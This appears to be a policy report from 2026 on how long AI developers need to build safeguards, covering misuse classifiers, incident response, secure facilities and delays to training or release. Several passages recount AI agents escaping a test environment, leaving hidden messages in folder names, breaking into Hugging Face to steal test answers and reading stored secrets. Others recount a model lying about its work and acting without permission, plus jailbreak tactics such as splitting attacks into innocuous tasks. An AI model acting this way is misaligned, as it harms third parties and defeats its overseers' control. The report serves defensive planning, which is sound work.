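Anthropic extended its classifiers to advanced hacking much faster than it had built the first ones. When it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said a general release of such abilities would have to wait for stronger safeguards, and Fable 5 followed in June. Anthropic describes the new classifiers as an extension of its earlier work. In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem by moving people from other teams.

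A company with a biology classifier can write rules for a new subject and reuse its software for generating training examples, its connections to its products and partner platforms, and its procedures for monitoring and exemptions. In Anthropic's experience, adding a subject can take a few months, provided the company can spare the staff and customers will accept a classifier that blocks too much.

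The company has to work out again where to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests. Security professionals look for flaws in software so that they can fix them, and they may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. An attacker can make identical requests. The difference may be who is asking and who owns the target, which the text of a request often doesn't show.

AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block in areas with few legitimate uses. In its tests, jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. This may be partly because developers had worked harder on biological safeguards, so the gap does not measure how hard cyber misuse is to block.

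Biology has the same problem once a classifier covers more than a narrow list of weapons questions. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. In 2025 Anthropic could block a small set of requests without affecting most biologists. By 2026 it was no longer certain that this was enough, and the broader classifier affected far more legitimate work.

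For cybersecurity, Anthropic blocked ambiguous requests along with clearly harmful ones. It also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin larger than in any of its earlier launches. According to the company, the Amazon researchers' technique got through only for requests within this margin. A wide margin can keep a small failure from becoming a dangerous one, but it also blocks work that is probably legitimate.

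To make this more tolerable, Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as lacking the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. According to Anthropic's early data, fewer than 1 session in 20 involved such a switch. By comparison, the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 1 query in 2,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects, but the gap suggests that a broad classifier affects much more ordinary work.

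A cyber classifier also needs different tests. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier on fixed questions to a chatbot, while a hacking agent may take hundreds of actions with software tools. More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing before Fable 5's launch produced no universal jailbreak. AISI still made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

A better classifier may never be enough for professionals who need the blocked abilities, because their requests can look the same as an attacker's. Anthropic therefore gives vetted defenders Mythos 5 without most of the cyber restrictions. It then has to judge people as well as requests, and it needs to have a vetting process in place before the model is ready.

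## How long it takes to build incident response and threat intelligence

Some attackers will get past even a good classifier, and a model under test may do damage while no classifier is running. The developer then has to notice the problem, stop it and find out what happened. This depends more on organisation than on new technology, but most of what it requires is hard to acquire once an incident has begun.

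| Component | Purpose | Can a developer buy it in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Retained logs | Reconstructing what an attacker or a model did | No |
| Detection rules | Raising an alert | Partly: vendors sell rules for common kinds of intrusion |
| Analysts | Judging alerts and tracing the damage | Partly: outside investigators can start within days but must learn the systems |
| On-call authority | Suspending accounts, stopping tests or withdrawing a model at any hour | Permission, yes; the tools for acting on it, usually not |
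| Contacts in government and at other companies | Warning victims and comparing evidence | Rarely, because trust and security clearances take time |
| Rehearsed procedures | Acting without first debating who decides | No |

Logs that were never kept can't be recovered, but keeping logs of customers' conversations reduces their privacy, so a developer has to decide in advance what to keep and for how long. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own records and also got lucky. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), its staff recovered some of the attacker's logs from an outside computer the attacker had been using as a base, and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

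Expertise is easier to hire. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike in the first days of its response, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. A smaller company might have to wait, especially if one attack hit many firms at once. Developers can also buy some detection rules. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. Elastic has a commercial interest in making that claim, and rules for ordinary company networks may not suit a developer's research systems.

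Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's analysts first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, whose safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they looked like an attacker's. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The company now advises defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident.

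### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a misuse case from detection to public report. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It believes the group is sponsored by the Chinese state. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

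The group's operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also broke each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed them, but a filter that judges one request at a time can easily miss such a pattern.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November, about two months after detection. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so how long it went unnoticed is unknown.

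Ten days is quick for an investigation of this size but slow compared with the attack. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Human operators spent at most 20 minutes on each task. The group also seems to have given other teams access to some victims' networks. Banning accounts stops attackers from using the model but doesn't remove them from networks they have already entered.

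### What had changed by autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then, every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was running largely autonomous attacks like those of the 2025 group. Investigators could no longer use an attack's sophistication to infer who was behind it.

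A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Rebuilding malware to evade a new detection rule used to be slow and expensive for such a group. With agents doing the rewriting, a new rule may give defenders much less time.

An access key identifies a paying customer, so whoever steals one can run attacks at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. One criminal group used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and a political hacker ran a whole campaign on stolen keys for a month. Other attacks were much faster. In one, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

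Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards than the models the attackers used. The safeguards may have prevented it, but attackers could also have avoided those models for other reasons or gone undetected.

OpenAI's recent cases are mostly less urgent. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns that used fake journalists and a fake think tank. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who tricked OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model. The earliest activity in that campaign dates from the first week of July, and OpenAI published its account on September 30.

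No single company sees all of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. When Anthropic traced several distillation campaigns to particular Chinese companies, some of the confirmation came from other firms that had seen the same actors. In a joint advisory (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI have since said that the companies running such campaigns deliberately spread their requests across providers so that none would see the whole pattern. The activity dates back to at least late 2024, nearly two years before the advisory.

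### When the models were the attackers

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was responding to an incident caused by its own models. It was testing how well they could hack, with the usual safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to prevent uncontrolled internet access. The models were agents, able to run programs and take many actions without supervision. They could fetch software through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and they used it to post messages and to get out of the test environment. Hugging Face believes they broke into its systems to steal the answers to the test.

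The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders discover that Artifactory has been compromised and take it offline |
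| July 7 | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt Artifactory |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version of the research model, found after the main shutdown |

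Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, using AI to sort real warnings from routine noise. The last action Hugging Face recovered came about two and a half days after the agents first obtained its credentials. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

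The July 19 alert came early on a Sunday morning in California, and OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During those hours, the agents took control of a machine underneath their test environment and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI finished shutting down the research models on July 23, except for the overlooked version, which it shut down on July 29. Containment took ten days from the last alert, or 32 days from the June alert that staff had dismissed.

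Detection partly worked, since OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI had no agreed rule for when to escalate a model's behaviour, and it had not defined clearly enough who could stop a test. Incident response leaders did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI also lacked a reliable way to halt a whole class of tests at once, and it monitored research work less closely than its staff's use of coding agents.

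OpenAI has since told the teams it pages to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It believes its new monitoring of the models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the June alert suggests that an earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Repairing the software did not remove what the models had learned. Agents that escaped after the July rebuild used a research model trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. These agents found a new way to leave messages, by putting them in folder names. Such incidents are not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

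### Building time

No AI developer has published how long it took to build a working response capacity, and the field has no established measurement of this, so the available evidence is indirect.

By August 26, five weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI had a new monitoring system running but was still extending it to more of its research. It was also still developing the escalation framework and the tools to halt tests across the company. So even an established company with money, executive attention and outside help needed more than five weeks for parts of the work. OpenAI had already been publishing reports on malicious users for more than two years, which suggests that experience with misuse does not necessarily prepare a company for misbehaving models.

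Schneier on Security compares the episode to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in November 1988. The Pentagon's research agency set up the first computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks. An international forum for such teams to share information followed in 1990, after a second worm exposed poor coordination between them. A first team can therefore form quickly if it draws on existing experts, while a network of trusted contacts takes longer. This history is only a rough guide, because the Carnegie Mellon team advised other organisations and did not run the systems under attack.

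Security clearances may be the slowest part. A developer can hire an analyst in a few months, but the analyst may need a clearance to see what an intelligence agency knows about an attacker. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the industry. Exercises are quick to hold, but fixing the faults they reveal may require new software or changes in who has authority. A reasonable guess is that a company that already has a security team would need several months to a year to build a basic capacity, but plans based on this guess should allow for a large error.

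### Reporting deadlines

Some rules already depend on developers having this capacity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines that vary by type of harm.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
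|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

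The deadlines in SB 53 start when the developer discovers the incident, and those in the EU Code start when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company with no logs or analysts could hardly write a useful report in two days, but it may also have little to report because it detects few incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident one day after linking it to its models, which was well within the Code's five-day deadline but ten days after the break-in began.

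SB 53 also counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so the state may not learn of a theft in time to prepare. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis. After the Hugging Face episode, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models. This requirement would address the missing shutdown tools.

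### Whether response can replace prevention

One clear advantage of relying on incident response is that bans fall mainly on people who misuse a model, whereas a broad classifier also blocks biologists and security professionals. A developer could therefore argue for weaker filters and faster investigations.

The argument works best when misuse takes many attempts and each does little harm. Suppose monitoring has a 1 percent chance of catching any one harmful use. If the uses are independent, the chance that an attacker escapes notice through n uses is 0.99ⁿ, which is 99 percent for a single use and about 0.7 percent for 500. Propaganda comes close to meeting both conditions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some social media posts uncovered a much larger operation while its audience was still relatively small.

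The calculation is too optimistic when attackers spread their work across accounts and companies, because no single monitor then covers all 500 uses. Blocking these attackers also may not stop them. The Chinese companies in the US agencies' advisory had software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

When a single act does irreversible harm, even perfect detection may come too late. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen and releases it, the developer can ban them, but banning them won't contain the pathogen. Good logs could still help the authorities find the person or anticipate a second attack.

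Incident response can stop the theft of model weights only while the thief is still copying them, because afterward the developer has no account to suspend and can't withdraw the model. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection takes 27 minutes, far less than the five and a half hours OpenAI took to begin stopping its tests. Limiting the connection to 100 megabits per second would extend the copying to 44 hours, so a response as fast as OpenAI's would be in time if the alert came when the copying began. But OpenAI's agents had first taken control of a machine in the test environment ten days before the July 19 alert. If a thief went unnoticed for that long, only a far stricter limit, such as 1 megabit per second, would leave time to intervene.

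## Whether a trigger leaves enough time: the calculation

A simple calculation using a growth rate and a lead time shows whether a trigger starts work on a safeguard early enough, but some of the inputs are very uncertain.

### The two formulas

A capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Let m be the danger level divided by the trigger level, so that m is 4 when the trigger sits at a quarter of the danger level. The capability reaches the danger level when 2^(t/d) equals m. Solving for t gives the warning time W:

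W = d × log₂(m)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger level. A trigger at half the danger level gives one doubling time of warning, and a trigger at a quarter gives two. A trigger at the danger level gives no warning, because m is 1 and so W is 0.

The time to spare, S, is:

S = W + H − E − L

Here H is the length of any delay to the model, E is the time needed for confirmation, and L is the lead time remaining when work on the safeguard begins. If S is negative, the dangerous capability exists for that many months without the safeguard.

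L depends on what the developer already has, so it is smaller for a company with a finished design and a suitable site than for one with neither. H includes a delay only if it holds back the danger in question, so postponing a release adds nothing to H when the danger is weight theft.

E adds time only when the developer waits for test results before it starts building safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model whatever the tests showed, so its E was close to zero.

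### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, except for the two doubling times, which are AISI's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the trigger is a horizon of 10 hours. Confirmation takes three months, and the developer does not delay the model. One safeguard, perhaps a classifier for a new subject, takes six months, and the other, a secure facility, takes 30 months.

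| Lead time | Doubling time | Warning time | Time to spare | Latest trigger that would have been early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 16 months | 7 months | 18 hours |
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 0.4 months | 10.6 hours |
| 30 months | 8 months | 16 months | 17 months late | 2.3 hours |
| 30 months | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 23.6 months late | 18 minutes |

Setting S to zero gives the last column, m = 2^((E + L − H)/d). At the faster growth rate, the trigger for the facility has to be set at about 1/130 of the danger level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in 2025, so roughly the next improvement on that model would have set off this trigger. Few people would have accepted a 16-minute horizon as a reason to build a facility meant to stop foreign intelligence services.

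If the rule is instead triggered only when a model reaches 40 hours, the six-month safeguard is nine months late and the facility is 33 months late, whatever the growth rate. Only a delay of the same length could close each gap.

A developer can also reduce L in advance. A company that met the SL5 Task Force's six-month goal for activation would need six months after the trigger instead of 30.

### The critical path

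L usually covers more than one job. Much of the work on SL5 can be done in parallel, but the safeguard is ready only when the slowest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path, is finished.

The durations below are invented to match the 30 months in the example.

| Chain | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Design and permits (6 months), construction (21) | 27 months |
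| Chips | Changes to the design (12), manufacture and delivery (12) | 24 months |
| Software | New research tools (12), security checks (3) | 15 months |
| Staff | Recruitment and vetting (12) | 12 months |
| Everything together | Joint test after all four chains are complete (3) | 30 months |

If the developer writes the research tools in one month instead of twelve, the facility still opens after 30 months. Cutting nine months from construction makes the facility open only three months earlier, because the chips then become the slowest part.

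Running work in parallel also creates more ways to be late. If each of the four chains has an 80 percent chance of finishing on schedule and the chances are independent, there is only a 41 percent chance that all four will. Real delays often have a common cause, such as a shortage of money, so the true figure is probably between 41 and 80 percent.

No such schedule is possible for the screening of outside data, which still needs a research breakthrough.

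### How uncertainty changes the answer

The six-month safeguard is ready 0.4 months early, which is less than two weeks. When AISI checked its 4.7-month estimate, it found a range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. The safeguard is 0.8 months late at 4.1 months and 1 month early at 5.0.

The real uncertainty is wider, because AISI's tests with a larger token budget imply a doubling time of about 3 months, and a safeguard planned for six months might take four or nine. This table gives the months to spare for each combination of doubling time and safeguard lead time, with the trigger still at a quarter of the danger level.

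| Lead time | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 2.4 | −1 |
| 6 months | 7 | 0.4 | −3 |
| 9 months | 4 | −2.6 | −6 |

The safeguard is ready on time under the middle estimate, but late in four of the nine cases. If all nine were equally likely, the developer would have a 44 percent chance of being late. Lowering the trigger to an eighth of the danger level adds one doubling time to every result. The safeguard is then late in only one of the nine cases, and ready with no time to spare in another.

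Better estimates would not change the answer for the 30-month facility. Even if builders finished it in 20 months and the capability doubled every 8 months, the facility would be seven months late, so the developer needs to start much earlier.

An earlier trigger makes the warning time harder to predict, because any error in the estimated doubling time is added again with each doubling. If the true doubling time is one month shorter than the estimate, a trigger at a quarter of the danger level gives two months less warning than expected, and one at 1/130 of that level gives seven months less.

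### Where the calculation can fail

**Task length is only a stand-in for danger.** Because m is a ratio, a systematic error in the human timings matters little if it affects the trigger and the danger level by the same factor. But the danger level is a judgement. AISI says its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems, so the 40 hours in the example is not based on a measurement. AISI gives no doubling time for biology, so a planner can't calculate W for that field from its results.

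**The danger level may be wrong.** If models become dangerous at 20 hours instead of 40, the warning time shrinks by one doubling time (8 or 4.7 months), and the six-month safeguard would be late by 1 or 4.3 months, respectively. If they become dangerous only above 40 hours, the threat would arrive later and the finished safeguard would go unused until then. Companies do revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

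**The test may understate what a model can do.** On AISI's exercises, a larger token budget raised the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, which would have put them past the 10-hour trigger. If that sevenfold gap persisted, a model that reached 10 hours on the small budget would reach about 70 on the large one. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an attacker who could pay for the large budget would have had a model past the danger level almost four months before the small-budget test reached the trigger.

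**The tests may be too easy to measure the danger level.** The longest exercise in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite could barely detect the trigger level in the example and could not measure the danger level. Similarly, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Once models have mastered a test, a trigger based on it can't give further warning.

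**Growth may come in jumps.** The formula assumes smooth progress, but a developer measures capability only in the models it tests. If the measured capability rose as much as the ExploitGym score did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from 39 to 130, one new model would use up 1.7 of the two doublings between the trigger and the danger level. Some abilities are even harder to measure before they appear. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. If a model's score stays at zero until the ability appears, no fraction of the danger level can serve as a trigger. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

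**Confirmation may take longer than three months.** According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic expects self-improving AI to become a concern when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. In August the company judged that this had not happened, but with less confidence than before. METR, an outside reviewer with extensive private data, agreed on November 5 that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But almost four months after July 15, METR could still say only that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

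A planner can guard against several of these errors by testing with generous budgets and setting the trigger lower. These precautions would not make the 30-month facility in the example ready in time, because it is late even when growth is smooth and the thresholds are right.

### Whether AI shortens lead times too

The calculation so far assumes that safeguards take as long to build as they used to. But the models that create the danger can also write code, and in 2026 they wrote it very fast. If lead times fall along with doubling times, a trigger that seems too late may still leave enough time.

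*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-documented case. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a full year to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He did it in 11 days using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the code and its history are public.

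Sumner began with about three hours of planning and a trial on three files. Then he ran many copies of Claude at once. One copy translated each file, and at least two others checked the translation for errors without seeing the first copy's reasoning. At its peak, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and correcting the process. Soon after the full run began, for example, the copies started to interfere with one another's work, and he had to forbid the commands responsible.

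The speed depended on Bun's existing test suite, which had a million checks that worked in any programming language. The agents could use it to find out whether the new program behaved like the old one. A team building a new safeguard often has no such reference, so it has to decide what the safeguard should do before anyone can test it.

Releasing the Rust version of Bun also took longer than writing it. Willison (2026) found it running on millions of devices in July, inside Anthropic's Claude Code. But more than two months after the rewrite, Bun's developers had not put it in a regular public release.

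For safeguards, the possible savings depend on the kind of work. A rough division would be:

| Work | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Research tools for an isolated network | Writing and testing the code | Checks by people the developer trusts |
| Misuse classifiers | Training examples, automated attacks, repairs | Deciding what to block, vetting customers |
| Incident response | Reading logs, tracing an intrusion | Agreeing who can stop a test, building trust with governments |
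| Secure chips | Parts of the design | Manufacture and delivery |
| Shielded buildings | Plans and paperwork | Construction and inspection |
| Vetted staff | Sorting applications | Interviews, access to government records |

Tests of recent models support this division. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR had earlier seen Mythos 5 choose poorly which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task. An AI agent can make a classifier pass its tests, but it is less reliable at judging whether those tests cover the right threats.

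AI assistance also creates new dependencies, and a developer whose schedule relies on one model could lose it partway through the work. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, recalls meeting Sumner while US export controls had made Fable unavailable. A safeguard against a misbehaving model is also hard to trust if the same model wrote and reviewed it. Thiergart and colleagues add that attackers may plant material designed to fool AI systems that review or strengthen code.

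AI's effect on timing depends on whether it speeds up the safeguard or the capability more. In the best case, AI cuts the safeguard's lead time from six months to one, while the capability still doubles every 4.7 months. The developer then has 5.4 months to spare instead of 0.4.

But suppose AI progress as a whole runs twice as fast, so the capability's doubling time falls to 2.35 months and the warning time to 4.7 months. If the safeguard now takes three months and confirmation still takes three, the safeguard is 1.3 months late. If confirmation also takes half as long, the developer has 0.2 months to spare. Speeding up everything equally halves the margin or the shortfall, so a safeguard that was late before is still late. The 30-month facility does worse because faster AI progress doesn't speed up construction. If confirmation still takes three months, the facility is 28.3 months late.

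Outsiders can't tell how close the industry is to that second case. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

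The argument from AI assistance therefore holds for software. A developer has a reason to wait before writing tools that a better model could write in a few days, provided the tests exist by then. The argument is weak for buildings, chips and vetted staff, which make up most of the critical path to SL5.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Safeguards may still be urgent for a developer whose current models are safe enough, if those models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models'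 limited capabilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

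If a model poses a low risk only because its abilities are limited, that lasts only until they grow. The developer has to finish its safeguards before then, so it must start at least L months ahead, or E + L months if it waits for confirmation. It may also have more left to build than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. A planner doing this calculation before the gap was found would have treated those classifiers as finished and set L to zero.

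Some of the reassuring evidence also comes too late to help with planning. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions to be "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this judgment because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have that kind of evidence about a model it hasn't released, let alone one it hasn't trained.

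Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a period of months. To safely postpone a facility that takes 30 months to build, a developer would need such a limit for at least that long.

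## Delaying training or release to gain time

When a safeguard will be late, the developer can hold back the model until the safeguard is ready. The developer can wait at several points in the model's life, and each choice leaves different risks in place.

### Four kinds of delay

The developer can delay the start of pre-training, staff use of the finished model, or public release. It can also release the model to a chosen group before everyone else.

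| Delay | What it prevents while it lasts | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Every risk from the new model, including theft of its weights | Theft, misuse and misbehaviour of the company's existing models |
| Before internal use | Misuse by most staff, sabotage in everyday work, use of the model to build its successor | Theft, harmful actions during training and tests |
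| Before public release | Misuse by customers | Theft, misuse by staff, harmful actions inside the company |
| Before general release, with early access for a chosen group | Misuse by the general public | Theft, misuse by staff, harmful actions inside the company, misuse through an approved user's account |

Only a delay before pre-training prevents theft, because until training starts there are no weights to steal. It also gives the developer time to improve the training data, which is hard to do afterwards. But it also pushes back every later step, so it can cost the company the most.

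The other three delays leave a powerful model on the company's computers. Postponing a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. Restricting internal use might not have helped either, since a developer has to run a model to test it.

A company can also delay just one use of a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. This gives safety researchers time to study the model before it speeds up work on its successor.

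News reports sometimes confuse delays to training with delays to release. Anthropic's latest six-week delay applies to pre-training, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a hold on a model's release. Anthropic has also paused some releases, without saying for how long.

### The delays of 2022 and 2026

In 2022 Anthropic used its first Claude model for safety research but delayed its release for about six months to avoid setting off a race between AI companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March.

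In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group, mainly so defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, later called the model perhaps the most emblematic evidence of AI's power and risks, because it could lead to disruption of finance, critical infrastructure and national security. The public waited about two months for similar abilities, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with new cyber classifiers in June.

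OpenAI's delays in September were less planned. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was the company's second such pause. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had improved its test security after the Hugging Face attack, but that the improvements were not enough.

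On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model planned for October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

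When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had a recent model, because GPT-6 Astra had launched earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Cancelling the release did not remove the new model from OpenAI's computers. In *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, Sunil (2026) reports that Jain said development should be safe inside the company too, but that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

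Anthropic's delays that autumn covered three of the four kinds. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It also moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve weight security and alignment. Amodei announced the new start date on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

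### What each delay could build

The delays are short compared with the lead times of most safeguards.

| Delay | Length | Safeguard | Typical lead time | Long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | About 6 months | Strong misuse classifiers | Up to 20 months for the first ones | No |
| Mythos Preview, before general release of similar abilities | About 2 months | Cyber classifiers, for a company that already had biology ones | A few months | Yes, with work done beforehand |
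| Wait before use in research | 14 days | Repairs to known weaknesses in a classifier | 1 to 10 days for many | Usually |
| Wait before use in research | 14 days | New monitoring across the company | More than 5 weeks at OpenAI | No |
| Pre-training, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Security software and procedures | 3 to 20 months for Anthropic's controls of 2025 | For part of the work |
| Pre-training, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | A facility that meets SL5 | Years | No |

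Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, lists four kinds of work that Anthropic plans for the six weeks. The company will fix vulnerabilities, set up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replace outside software with its own, and clean up the data and training exercises that shape a model's behaviour. AI can speed up much of this work, and none of it requires a new building. A restricted cluster is a step towards the isolated networks of SL5, but it lacks SL5's shielded rooms and special chips.

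Constantin reports that Anthropic's engineers have also fixed over 18,000 security flaws inside the company. That number doesn't measure how much harder the weights are to steal, because many of the flaws may have been trivial and a capable attacker needs only one route that is still open.

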